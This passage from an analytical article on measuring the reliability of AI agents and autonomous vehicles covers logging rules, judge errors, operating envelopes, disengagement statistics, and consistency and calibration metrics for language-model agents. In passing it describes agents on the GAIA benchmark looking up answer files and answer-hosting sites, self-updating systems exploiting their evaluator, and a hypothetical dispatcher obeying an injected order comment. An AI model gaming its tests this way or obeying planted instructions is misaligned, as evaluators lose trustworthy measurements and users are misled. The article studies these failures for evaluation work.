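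Even with a good choice of events, testers can disagree about what happened. Barke and Murali consider the rule that agents cannot acquire a resource twice without a release in between. Suppose an agent acquires a file and then delegates the work on it to a helper agent, which also acquires the file. One tester treats the delegation as a release and logs "acquire, release, acquire, release", which obeys the rule. Another records the first agent's release only when the helper has finished and logs "acquire, acquire, release, release", which violates it. If the agent delegates in 30 of 100 runs, the first tester will report no failures and the second will report 30 from the same recordings.

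Barke and Murali conclude that designers must define how to translate a run into a log as carefully as they define the rule itself. The rule's purpose can guide them. If the rule exists to stop two agents from changing a file at once, and the first agent did nothing while it waited, then nothing went wrong.

The basic terms in a requirement can also be hard to evaluate. A cooking agent should not serve rotten food, but a program can't look up whether food is rotten the way it can look up whether a customer has logged in. A learned model may have to judge, and Barke and Murali note that such judgements are now easy to obtain but difficult to trust. The meaning of a term can also vary with context. For example, "busy intersection" means something different at rush hour than at two in the morning.

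Errors by the judge can seriously distort a failure count. Suppose a cooking agent serves 1,000 meals, of which 10 are rotten. The judge misses two of those and wrongly marks 2 per cent of the good meals, about 20, as rotten. It then reports about 28 failures instead of 10, most of them false. If the agent chooses its ingredients using the same model as the judge, it may also tend to serve the rotten food that the judge misses.

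Barke and Murali suggest recording how terms relate, for example that food cannot be both rotten and safe to eat. A judge that applies both labels to the same chicken has made a mistake. This check won't catch a judge that consistently calls rotten chicken safe, so someone still has to compare a sample of its verdicts with the actual condition of the chicken. Rabanser and colleagues use a language model to judge whether agents have broken rules such as not exposing personal data, and someone has to check a sample of its verdicts too.

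### Right answers from bad reasoning

Suppose the invented dispatcher gives an urgent order to robot 4, assuming it is the nearest without checking where the robots are. Robot 4 happens to be the nearest, and the medicine arrives on time. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* still counts this as a reasoning failure. It defines reliable reasoning as the probability that an agent, over repeated demands, reaches conclusions by steps that follow from the available information, rest on checked sources, adequately account for the task's constraints, and don't contradict one another from run to run.

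A good argument for this position is that reliability concerns what will happen on the next demand. A lucky answer is poor evidence about that, since robot 4 may be in the basement tomorrow.

One objection is that the steps a language model writes down may not be the steps that produced its answer. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* itself warns that a fluent chain of reasoning can be a justification after the fact. A tester who counts bad explanations as failures may therefore penalise a sound decision because it is clumsily explained, or pass a guess because the explanation is elegant. Developers who select agents this way could improve the explanations without improving the decisions.

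The position also fits badly with the standard vocabulary. In Avižienis and colleagues' terms, an unsupported belief inside the dispatcher is at most an error, and there is no failure if the right medicine arrives on time. Human experts also sometimes act on judgements they can't fully justify, like the pilot who recognises a bad sound.

Faulty reasoning counts as a failure when the reasoning is part of what the user asked for. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* cites a report that Deloitte Australia wrote for the government, which contained nonexistent references and a fabricated court quotation, apparently generated by AI. The report's readers needed to check its evidence, so it would have been defective even if every conclusion had been right.

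Testers can avoid much of the difficulty by looking at what the agent did rather than at its account of its reasons. In one of Barke and Murali's examples, an agent tries to refund an order although the shop's records show the customer hasn't sent the item back. Its request has the correct form, but nothing in the log supports it. The invented hospital can similarly check whether the dispatcher looked up the robots' positions before it chose one. The hospital should count unsupported decisions separately from late medicines, because the former are warnings about future failures while the latter have already affected patients.

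*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* also counts a system as successful when it detects that its reasoning is incomplete or unsupported, and abstains or asks a person instead of inventing an answer. This is sensible if a person is available. For example, a dispatcher that can't tell which of two patients with the same name needs a drug should ask.

If referrals count as successes, a dispatcher could achieve a perfect record by referring every order to the pharmacist. Suppose one dispatcher handles 970 of 1,000 orders correctly and gets 30 wrong, while a second handles 700 correctly, gets one wrong and refers 299. The second scores 99.9 per cent and the first 97 per cent. If referrals count as failures, the second scores only 70 per cent.

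The hospital needs to know whether the pharmacist can deal with 299 extra orders in time, and neither way of scoring measures that. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* does account for the extra work, by also proposing to measure unnecessary interventions and the time people spend on reviews. Even a justified referral is a failure if nobody answers it while a patient is in cardiac arrest, so reporting correct answers, wrong answers and referrals separately would be clearer than calling every justified referral a success.

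### Does reliability include having the right goals?

Researchers disagree about how much "reliability" should cover. The organisers of the Dagstuhl seminar included the expectation that a system will "do the right thing" when its objectives conflict, and the seminar's schedule lists a talk by Neil Yorke-Smith on "Reliable Alignment of Goals and Norms". Rabanser and colleagues measure how agents behave under natural variation and accidental faults, and leave out value alignment (whether an agent's goals match human values) and deliberate attacks. Farrell and colleagues are somewhere in between, since they list ethics and social norms as qualities to consider in addition to reliability, but also write that reliability depends on whether the system's components make sound choices.

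An agent can consistently pursue the wrong goal. Suppose the hospital wants the hypothetical dispatcher to minimise harm from late medicines, but it instead minimises the distance its robots travel. Every day, it leaves urgent orders for distant wards until last.

Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of an agent's results on each task as

(2p − 1)²

where *p* is the fraction of repeated runs in which the agent succeeds. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that always fails also scores 1. This is deliberate, because they want to measure reliability independently of how often the agent is right. The dispatcher could therefore miss the deadline for a distant ward on every run and get full marks for consistency.

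If the test counts late deliveries of urgent medicines as failures, the dispatcher's low success rate will at least show that something is wrong. But if the test checks only whether each box reached the right ward by the end of the day, the dispatcher will look accurate and consistent. If it is also confident of success, it will score well on predictability too, and none of its scores will show the problem.

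On the organisers' broader view, the dispatcher was unreliable from the start, and a nurse on a distant ward would agree. But that view also has a weakness, because two people who rank the wards differently will count different numbers of failures in the same log.

The classical vocabulary settles part of this dispute because Avižienis and colleagues judge a system by its purpose as well as its specification. The hospital bought the dispatcher to get medicines to patients in time, so a dispatcher that saves distance but delivers medicines late is failing. Calling this a failure does not require a theory of ethics. The narrow measurements are still useful if someone has first checked that the test's definition of success matches the system's purpose.

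In the remaining cases, people disagree about what the system is for. If two wards both want priority, the hospital has to choose between them. Any failure rate it publishes will depend on that choice, so it should state the choice alongside the rate.

Rabanser and colleagues make a separate decision to leave out deliberate attacks, whereas *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* includes expected adversarial conditions in the operating envelope. Suppose an order in the invented hospital contains the comment "deliver before everything else", and the dispatcher obeys it. Rabanser and colleagues want to measure this as an accidental fault if a nurse copied the comment from an old order by mistake, but not if a thief typed it to draw the robots away from the pharmacy, even though the dispatcher does the same thing in both cases.

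Both are failures from the hospital's point of view, but separating them matters for estimating reliability. The hospital can estimate how often nurses paste the wrong comment and include that in the operational profile. A thief looks for a comment that works and then uses it every time, so that comment's frequency in past orders is a poor guide to how often the dispatcher will fail.

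## Operating conditions, robustness and systems that change

An operational profile can go out of date. If the invented hospital opens a children's ward, its dispatcher will receive orders for unfamiliar doses from nurses who have never used it. The old failure rate may then no longer apply, even if the software is unchanged. If the software has changed too, the old rate describes an earlier version. Anyone who claims that a system is reliable therefore has to state which conditions and which version the claim covers.

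### The operating envelope

The *operating envelope* is the set of users, inputs, surroundings and tools that the developers' reliability claim covers. In the invented hospital, it might be orders typed by trained staff, dry corridors on three floors, and at least one working lift. Developers can't use a failure rate measured under those conditions to predict how the system will perform on a day when both lifts are out.

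For road vehicles, engineers call the envelope the *operational design domain*, meaning the conditions in which a driving system is meant to work properly. A robotaxi's domain might be the streets of one city at up to 40 miles an hour, in any weather except snow. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025), which applies the idea to farm machines, notes that the domain matters most at Levels 3 to 5 of the usual scale of driving automation, where the system performs the whole driving task.

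The British standard PAS 1883 (2020) and the international standard ISO 34503 (2023), both cited in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026), help engineers describe these domains. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) describes such classifications as trees, with general concepts at the top and more specific features lower down. Weather might branch into rain, for example, and rain into rates of rainfall. Engineers use the domain to derive design requirements and test scenarios.

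The safety claim depends on this description. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) explains that a developer must show that a function is free of unreasonable risk in its intended context, which is impossible unless that context is defined. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes operational design domains for AI systems in general, and observes that people who audit AI have not made defining them a priority.

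### Reliable within narrow limits

Farrell and colleagues found that most deployed autonomous systems work only under substantial constraints on their surroundings, the people they interact with, or what they do. A robot that maintains a solar farm works inside a fence and has little contact with people. DAISY, the triage system, uses input from real clinicians, but its developers have not yet evaluated it with real patients. The clearest successes are in closed factories and warehouses.

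Farrell and colleagues don't regard such limits as necessarily a shortcoming, because limits can make a system feasible to deploy and certify. But they also warn that if designers constrain a system badly, it may be safe only because it is no longer meaningfully autonomous.

How serious this objection is depends on what the designers constrain. If the hospital bars its robots from the top floor, they still choose their own routes on the other floors, so they are just as autonomous. If the hospital instead makes them follow a painted line and wait for a porter whenever something blocks it, the porter makes most of the decisions. A low collision rate would then still be good for patients, but it would be poor evidence that robots can navigate a hospital on their own.

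Regulators can also change the limits. Rules announced in the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) allow the department to restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speeds and weather conditions when public safety requires it. Local emergency officials can close an area to driverless vehicles, and manufacturers must direct their vehicles to leave it within two minutes.

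A system also needs something safe to do when it can no longer work normally. One of Farrell and colleagues' case studies is a drone that inspects underground mines, where it has no GPS and may lose its signal. Its engineers concentrated on making sure it can retrace its path and land if that happens.

### Reliable, robust or resilient

*Robustness* means keeping acceptable performance when inputs, tools or surroundings depart from normal. *Resilience* is the ability to recover after a disruption interrupts service. Authors often use the two words loosely, but a system can have one without the other, and a reliable system may have neither.

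Suppose the invented hospital wants 99 per cent of deliveries on time when the floors are dry and at least 90 per cent when they are wet. It also wants any robot that fails to be working again within five minutes. It tries three models:

| Model | On time, dry floors | On time, wet floors | Time to resume work after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable only | 99.5% | 40% | 2 hours, with a technician |
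| Robust only | 95% | 94% | 2 hours, with a technician |
| Resilient only | 92% | 60% | 1 minute, unaided |

If the floors are wet on one trip in 100, the reliable model delivers 98.9 per cent of its boxes on time, compared with about 95 per cent for the robust one. The robust model does better only if the floors are wet on more than about 8 trips in 100. Robustness is therefore most valuable to a hospital that isn't confident its operational profile is accurate. The resilient model fails most often, but it never leaves a ward without a robot for two hours.

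The recovery times depend on the hospital as well as the robots, since a technician based on the same floor would shorten them. Farrell and colleagues similarly argue that a system's ability to carry on through a disruption is hard to separate from the larger system around it. Robustness is easier to test in isolation, and Rabanser and colleagues give language-model agents a separate score for it.

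### New inputs and new kinds of object

*Distribution shift* occurs when the inputs a system receives in use follow a different probability distribution from those its developers used to train and test it. Farrell and colleagues point out that developers calculate performance from the data they have, and nothing guarantees that these data represent the world the system will operate in.

In one of their examples, a vision system trained on few pictures of people carrying umbrellas may miss a pedestrian in the rain. The input is unfamiliar, but the right answer, "pedestrian", is already among the system's categories. The developers can collect more such pictures, measure how often the system misses the people in them, and retrain it.

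Their other example, new forms of road furniture, is harder to deal with. If a city installs a kind of barrier that didn't exist when the developers trained the system, every label the system can give it will be wrong, unless one of them means "unknown". Pictures of the barrier will help only after somebody has added a category for it and decided what the car should do when it detects one. An older test set cannot reveal the problem because it contains no such barriers.

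An operating envelope gives only partial protection. Developers can exclude heavy rain, but they can't exclude by name an object that nobody has invented yet. The standard vocabulary may also be too coarse to describe known conditions. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* adds concepts to the ISO classification to describe complex driving scenes.

The consequences of a mistake also depend on what the car does next. Farrell and colleagues note that it may be far less serious to mistake a give-way sign for a stop sign than for a 30 mph sign. In the first case the car stops unnecessarily, and in the second it may drive straight into a junction. A developer who reports only the percentage of correct labels will count these mistakes equally.

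### Systems that change themselves

Engineers design *self-adaptive* systems to change themselves in response to new conditions, so the system in use may differ from the one they tested. Farrell and colleagues describe a common design, MAPE-K, in which a program repeatedly monitors, analyses, plans and executes, using a shared store of knowledge.

In the invented hospital, a supervising program could work as follows:

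1. It monitors how long the robots' trips take.
2. It analyses the times and finds that one lift has become slow.
3. It plans to send the robots to the other lift during the morning rush.
4. It executes the plan by changing the robots' route settings.

The shared knowledge would include the floor map and the usual speed of each lift.

Such a loop can also supervise a BDI agent and change its goals, its plan library or how it chooses intentions. Someone who inspected the library before such a change may then be wrong about what the agent will do afterwards.

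Evidence gathered before a system adapts can still apply afterwards if engineers can list the possible results of the adaptation in advance. If the supervisor can only choose between four route settings for the whole fleet, engineers can test all four, and the switches between them, before release. If it chooses separately for each of ten robots, there are 4^10, or about a million, combinations, and the engineers need an argument for testing only some of them. If the dispatcher instead learns from its deliveries and changes its own parameters, nobody can list its future versions.

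Evidence can also become outdated while the software stays the same. Farrell and colleagues mention changes in law and in public attitudes, which may alter the properties engineers should check. Even if a robot has passed every test of the old requirements, there could be no evidence that it meets the new ones.

### Treating updates as repairs

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* extends its rule of retesting whatever a change affects to systems that improve themselves. It proposes that every update such a system keeps should count as a repair, with a recorded version, independent testing, and a comparison of failures before and after. A person must also confirm any consequential change.

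The comparison is necessary because an update can damage abilities the system already had. A better test score is not enough to show that the system has improved at the task, since the system may have exploited the evaluator instead.

This proposal is sound, but it limits how often a system can change. Suppose the invented dispatcher handles 500 orders a day. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it fails on no more than 1 order in 1,000, it must handle 2,995 orders without a failure, which takes six days. If the dispatcher updates itself every night, no version handles more than 500 orders, and a day without failures shows, at the same confidence, only that the version fails on no more than about 6 orders in 1,000.

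The hospital could allow fewer updates, or replay old orders in a simulator to test each version faster. It could also argue that an update is too small to matter, but it would need evidence for this. One new sentence in a language model's instructions can affect every order.

### Measuring reliability growth

*Reliability growth* is a fall in the failure rate over time as engineers find and repair faults. Repairs don't guarantee growth, because they can introduce new faults. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* looks for growth in 479 *disengagements*, or exits from autonomous mode, by test cars on public roads in California between December 2017 and November 2019.

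Raw counts would be misleading, because a company that drives more will usually have more disengagements. Mileage also changes considerably from year to year. Companies logged about 4.5 million test miles in the year to November 2024, according to California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025), after more than 9 million in the previous period. The analysis therefore treats the number of disengagements by manufacturer *m* in month *t* as a Poisson variable, the standard model for counts of independent events, with mean

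exp(α_m + β_m t) × x_mt

Here *x* is the number of miles driven that month, α sets the starting rate and β is the monthly trend. If β is negative, disengagements per mile fall by a fixed percentage each month.

For Waymo, the robotaxi company, the estimate of β is −0.021, or about 2 per cent fewer disengagements per mile each month. Over two years this would be a fall of nearly 40 per cent. The standard error is 0.011, which gives a 90 per cent confidence interval from −0.039 to −0.003. This looks like an improvement, though the evidence is weak, since a 95 per cent interval would just include zero.

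However, the variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, and the variance of Waymo's monthly counts was 2.03 times what the Poisson model predicts. Such *overdispersion* can arise when events come in clusters. A bad software version might cause ten disengagements in a week, which are weaker evidence of the long-term trend than ten with separate causes. To allow for the extra variation, the analysis multiplies the standard error by √2.03. This raises it to 0.016 and widens the 90 per cent interval to between −0.047 and 0.005, so Waymo's apparent improvement is no longer distinguishable from zero.

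The results for all four companies are as follows:

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly trend (β) | Standard error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −0.021 | 0.016 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −0.072 | 0.012 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −0.146 | 0.042 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.008 | 0.023 |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate per mile. The declines of about 7 per cent a month at Cruise and 14 per cent at Pony AI remain clear after the correction. Zoox drove too few miles for its flat trend to mean much. Waymo may also have improved, since its interval includes a fall of more than 4 per cent a month, but the data are insufficient to confirm it.

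Even the clear declines don't prove that repairs worked. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* acknowledges that changes in the fleet or its routes could affect the counts. If Cruise had moved its tests to easier streets, its rate would have fallen without any change to the software.

### Why a disengagement is not a crash

Waymo announced in 2019 that its miles per disengagement had risen from 5,600 to 11,000. These figures are nearly seven years old, and disengagements were a doubtful measure even then. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) called the statistic "messy" because different teams reported different things.

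A cautious safety driver who takes over at every awkward junction will raise the disengagement count even if the car would have coped, while a car that runs a red light before the driver can react may not add to it. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) says the reports are not meant for comparing companies. Companies don't have to report disengagements from operations under a deployment permit, so the reports leave out fleets in commercial service.

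California's DMV dropped disengagement reporting in its 2026 rules because the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights", according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. Manufacturers must now report system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking and mileage. The DMV's proposal defined hard braking numerically so that an instrument can detect it. One of the conditions was a deceleration of more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second.

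A "system failure" is a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from reliably performing its part of the driving. During testing, it counts only if the safety driver takes over in response. Applying this definition still requires judgement, for example about whether a car has malfunctioned if it misreads a sign while working exactly as its developers designed it.

### Fleet data from 2025 and 2026

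Test cars logged more than 9 million miles in California in the year to November 2025, but the disengagement figures are hard to interpret. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group critical of robotaxi plans by Uber and its partner Nuro, used DMV data to show that Nuro's average fell from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025. Disengagements per mile more than tripled, the opposite of reliability growth. Nuro's software may have become worse, or the company may have tested it in harder conditions.

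Crashes of cars with no human driver are better evidence. By Waymo's count, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They had 0.01 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles, 95 per cent fewer than the 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. The rate of crashes with any reported injury was 82 per cent lower. Waymo selects and analyses the data itself, but it uses crash reports that federal rules require, publishes the underlying figures, and bases its methods on peer-reviewed papers.

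These results cover surface streets but not freeways, in cities without appreciable snow. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads. Waymo hasn't driven enough miles to compare fatal crashes separately. The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the comparison is with existing traffic, not with a careful, sober driver.

Waymo's figures also combine many versions of its software and hardware. The company says that dividing the miles between versions would weaken the statistics, and that recent driving makes up a larger share of the total. It assesses each new version through a *safety case*, a structured argument that the system is safe enough to release. The 95 per cent reduction is therefore evidence of the newest version's safety only to the extent that this version resembles earlier ones or that the release process catches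 harmful changes.

The published reductions in serious-injury crashes are weak evidence of reliability growth, because each total includes the previous one and the number of serious crashes is very small. Waymo reported a 92 per cent reduction at about 170 million miles, and Waymo (2026) reported 94 per cent at 220 million. The latest figure is 95 per cent. If the human benchmark stayed roughly constant, the rounded percentages imply about three such crashes at each date. Even at an unchanged rate of three per 170 million miles, there would be about a one in six chance of no serious crashes in the next 100 million. Crashes with any injury are much more frequent, and their reduction stayed at 82 per cent throughout.

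## Consistency and predictability in language-model agents

The fourth premise of classical reliability is that the same input gives the same result. Language-model agents often violate it, even when testers turn off all deliberate randomness.

### Why the same task can succeed once and fail the next time

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software then picks one. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token, which should in principle make every run identical.

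Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever they could, but the agents' results still varied from run to run. They attribute the remaining variation to rounding, the load on the provider's servers, and the order in which chips do calculations.

The order of additions matters because computers round. A computer that kept only three significant digits would add 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right and get 100, because each 0.4 would be rounded away. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 101. Servers handle requests from many users in batches, and the size of a batch can affect the order of the additions, so the results of an agent's arithmetic can depend on how many requests other users are sending.

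The actual rounding differences are far smaller than this and usually have no effect. But if two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that token. In the hospital example, the dispatcher might begin its plan with "Check" on one run and "Assign" on the next, and so look up the robots' positions only on the first run.

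Users can't set the temperature of reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, so Rabanser and colleagues left those models at their default settings. An agent's surroundings can also change between runs. A web page may be slow or missing, and a customer may phrase a reply differently. Repeated runs therefore measure the combined variability of the agent and whatever it interacts with.

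### Two agents with the same average

When an agent attempts each task *k* times, *pass@k* is the share of tasks on which at least one run succeeds, and *pass^k* is the share on which all *k* succeed. If the agent solves a task with probability *p* on each independent run, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and its chance of succeeding every time is p^k. Testers average these chances over all tasks.

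Suppose two agents each succeed on 80 per cent of runs. One always solves the same 80 per cent of tasks and always fails the rest, while the other has a 0.8 probability of solving each task. Outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the agent's probability of solving a given task, so it is 1 for the first agent and 0.36 for the second.

| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
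|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| At least one success in five runs (pass@5) | 80% | 99.97% |
| Five successes in five runs (pass^5) | 80% | 33% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

A test that runs each task once can't distinguish a steady agent, which always solves the same 80 per cent of tasks, from an erratic one, which has an 80 per cent chance of solving any task. The erratic agent is better if somebody can easily check each answer and ask for another attempt, since it will solve nearly every task within five tries, while the steady agent will never solve the remaining 20 per cent. An unattended agent that dispatches hospital robots rarely gets another attempt, because the robot has left by the time anybody notices a mistake. The steady agent is usually better for this job, because the hospital can find out which orders it gets wrong and give those to a person.

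Five runs also give only a rough estimate of *p*. An agent that solves a task five times out of five could still have a true success rate as low as 55 per cent on that task, at the 95 per cent confidence level used for the lift controller. Five runs also overestimate consistency on average. A task can score only 1, 0.36 or 0.04, and the erratic agent would average about 0.49 instead of its true value of 0.36.

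Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the dashboard that Rabanser and colleagues maintain, explains that an earlier version of their consistency formula gave a score of zero to every task on which the runs disagreed at all, so four successes out of five counted the same as three. Four readers independently pointed out the mistake. Because the formula has since changed, consistency scores from the preprint are not comparable with the current ones.

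Repairs also take longer to check when results vary from run to run. If the dispatcher got a particular order right 80 per cent of the time before a change to its instructions, engineers would need 14 successes in a row to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the change has raised that rate.

### How Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and combine several steps. In τ-bench, an agent acts as an airline's customer service representative, talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. The agent succeeds if the database ends up in the right state.

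Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. Excluding the faulty tasks noticeably improved the predictability scores, because an agent that solves a task correctly and reports high confidence looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

GAIA had a different problem. Agents could open the file that held each question and its answer, and many immediately visited websites that host copies of the answers. An agent that looks up the answer will seem accurate and consistent even if it can't do the task. Before producing the final results, the team removed the answers from the files, disguised the benchmark's name and blocked access to the common copies.

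Every agent attempted each task five times under normal conditions. The team then varied the conditions in three ways:

- GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, reworded each task five times in the style of real users, with typos and abbreviations.
- The test software injected faults such as timeouts and server errors into 20 per cent of the agent's calls to its tools.
- The tools returned the same information in a different format, for example "2:00 PM" in place of "14:00:00".

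After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its own answer from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then checked the record of the run for broken rules.

From these runs the team calculated twelve metrics, all on a scale from 0 to 1, and grouped them under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The overall reliability score is the plain average of the first three groups:

R = (R_consistency + R_robustness + R_predictability) / 3

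### Consistent outcomes, steps and costs

The 15 agents' outcome consistency, averaged over both benchmarks, ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. An agent would score 0.87 if all five of its runs agreed on 80 per cent of tasks and one run differed from the other four on the rest. Rabanser and colleagues call consistency low for all models. That is fair for a system that works unattended, but an assistant at that level could be useful if its user checks every answer.

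An agent can also score high for consistency by failing consistently. According to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, Claude 3 Haiku, a small 2024 model, succeeded in 20.5 per cent of runs but scored 0.76 for outcome consistency. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, it got 12.9 per cent right and tied for the highest outcome consistency, 0.84, with an agent that got 79.2 per cent right.

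Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. Claude 3 Haiku's results suggest that some of the difference arises simply because a model that can't do most tasks fails at them every time.

Two of the metrics compare the steps that an agent takes on different runs. *Distributional* consistency measures how closely the frequency of each kind of action matches between runs, and *sequential* consistency measures how closely the order matches. If the invented dispatcher checks the robots, then the lifts, then assigns the order, and on the next run checks the lifts before the robots, its distributional consistency is 1, but its sequential consistency is only 1/3 because two of the three steps change position. Princeton's *Methodology* limits these comparisons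 to successful runs.

The agents scored between 0.77 and 0.90 for consistency in the kinds of action they took, but only between 0.58 and 0.78 for consistency in the sequence. Rabanser and colleagues see this as a sign of unstable planning. Part of the gap comes from the metrics, however, because two runs with the same sequence must have the same mix of actions, but two runs with the same mix can have different sequences. A different sequence may also be harmless, as it would be if the dispatcher checked everything before assigning the order. The sequence matters more if auditors need to follow every run, or if engineers have to undo one that stopped halfway.

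The last consistency metric measures how much an agent's use of time, money and tool calls varies between runs. For each resource, the team divided the standard deviation across runs by the mean, then averaged these ratios and took exp(−average). GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, scored 0.61 on GAIA, so the standard deviation was on average about half the mean. A hospital that pays by the token would find it hard to budget for such an agent.

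### Faults and rewordings

Each robustness metric is a ratio:

robustness = min(success rate under changed conditions / normal success rate, 1)

Twelve of the 15 agents kept at least 95 per cent of their normal success rate when the software injected faults. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that models handle technical failures well, but the test may have been mild. In their published pseudocode, the software that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30, 50 and then 70 per cent chance of success, so all three retries fail only 10.5 per cent of the time. If the real software works the same way, the agents saw a fault on about 2 per cent of their calls rather than 20 per cent.

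Rewording the task caused more trouble. On GAIA, one agent kept only 0.69 of its normal success rate of 46.7 per cent, which implies that it answered about 32 per cent of the reworded questions correctly. Another agent lost nothing. Most leading models handled rewordings well on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because an airline request leads to only a few valid actions, however the customer phrases it. On GAIA, a slightly different reading of the question can start a very different web search.

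In the invented hospital, two nurses who order the same medicine in different words may therefore get different service. Testers won't discover this by repeating one nurse's exact words a hundred times.

### Knowing when an answer is likely to be wrong

An agent that sometimes fails is easier to use if it signals when it is likely to fail. Rabanser and colleagues recount a case in which Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline's policy did not allow this, but the chatbot gave no sign of uncertainty that might have led him to check. A tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages.

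Rabanser and colleagues distinguish two abilities. An agent is well *calibrated* if it is right about 80 per cent of the time when it says it is 80 per cent confident. To measure this, they sort the answers into ten bands by confidence, and calculate

calibration = 1 − Σ (share of answers in band) × |success rate − average confidence|

*Discrimination* is the probability that an agent was more confident in a randomly chosen success than in a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. An agent whose confidence doesn't distinguish successes from failures scores 0.5.

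The hypothetical dispatcher could have good calibration and poor discrimination, or the reverse. If it gets 80 per cent of orders right and reports 80 per cent confidence every time, its calibration is perfect but its discrimination is 0.5, which is no better than chance. The pharmacist would expect 20 mistakes in 100 orders but wouldn't know which orders to check. If the dispatcher instead reported 60 per cent confidence for every correct order and 50 per cent for every wrong one, it would be badly calibrated, but she could find all the mistakes by checking the orders marked 50 per cent.

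Calibration has improved in recent models, particularly Anthropic's Claude models. Agents were still severely overconfident on τ-bench, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed even a modest ability to raise their success rate there by declining the tasks on which their confidence was lowest. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. The most accurate agent on GAIA answers four in five questions correctly but had the lowest discrimination score, 0.57, which means its confidence hardly indicates which answers are wrong.

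For the overall score, the team uses the *Brier score* rather than either ability directly. This is 1 minus the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. It rewards both abilities, but it also depends on how often the agent is right. An agent that always claims to be certain of success gets a Brier score equal to its success rate, so it would appear to become more predictable just by solving more tasks. This is in tension with the team's aim of measuring reliability independently of accuracy.

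The agents also rate their own confidence after the task, so a low rating comes too late to prevent an irreversible action such as a payment. The team chose this method because users of commercial models generally cannot see the models' internal probabilities.

### Why safety stays out of the average

The safety score combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how serious the violations are:

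safety = 1 − P(violation) × average severity of violations

Low, medium and high severity count as 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Rabanser and colleagues report this score separately because an average can hide rare disasters, and they recommend a hard constraint against any deterioration in the score.

Scoring safety separately solves only half the problem, because the safety score is itself an average. According to Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, GPT-5.5 scored 0.96 for safety, although it broke a rule in 6.4 per cent of tasks and the average severity of those violations was 0.6, slightly worse than medium. An agent that did catastrophic harm in one task out of 100 and behaved perfectly in the others would score 0.99.

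The raw list of violations is more informative. The most common were incorrect charges and refunds, and the newest models had markedly fewer violations than older ones. An airline deciding whether to use such an agent would want to know the size of the largest wrong refund, which a score between 0 and 1 cannot show.

### Will more capable models simply be reliable?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs separate research because current models are far from perfect, and two models with the same success rate can fail in very different ways. They agree with critics of such research that a model that always succeeds is automatically consistent.

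The formula for outcome consistency implies that an agent with an average success rate of *a* has an outcome consistency of at least (2a − 1)². This minimum is only 0.36 at a success rate of 80 per cent, but 0.81 at 95 per cent and 0.96 at 99 per cent. A capable enough agent is therefore also consistent, but a dispatcher that gets 99 per cent of its 500 daily orders right still makes five mistakes a day.

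Below that range, progress is uneven. A comparison of GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.2, released four months earlier, illustrates this:

| | GAIA, GPT-5.2 | GAIA, GPT-5.5 | τ-bench, GPT-5.2 | τ-bench, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 33.2% | 62.8% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Fault robustness | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rewording robustness | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
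| Calibration | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Overall reliability | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

On GAIA, the success rate nearly doubled while outcome consistency hardly changed and discrimination fell slightly. Most of the rise in overall reliability came from robustness. The small gain in consistency on τ-bench may be due to chance, because there are only 26 tasks and a single task going from four successes to five raises the average by 0.025.

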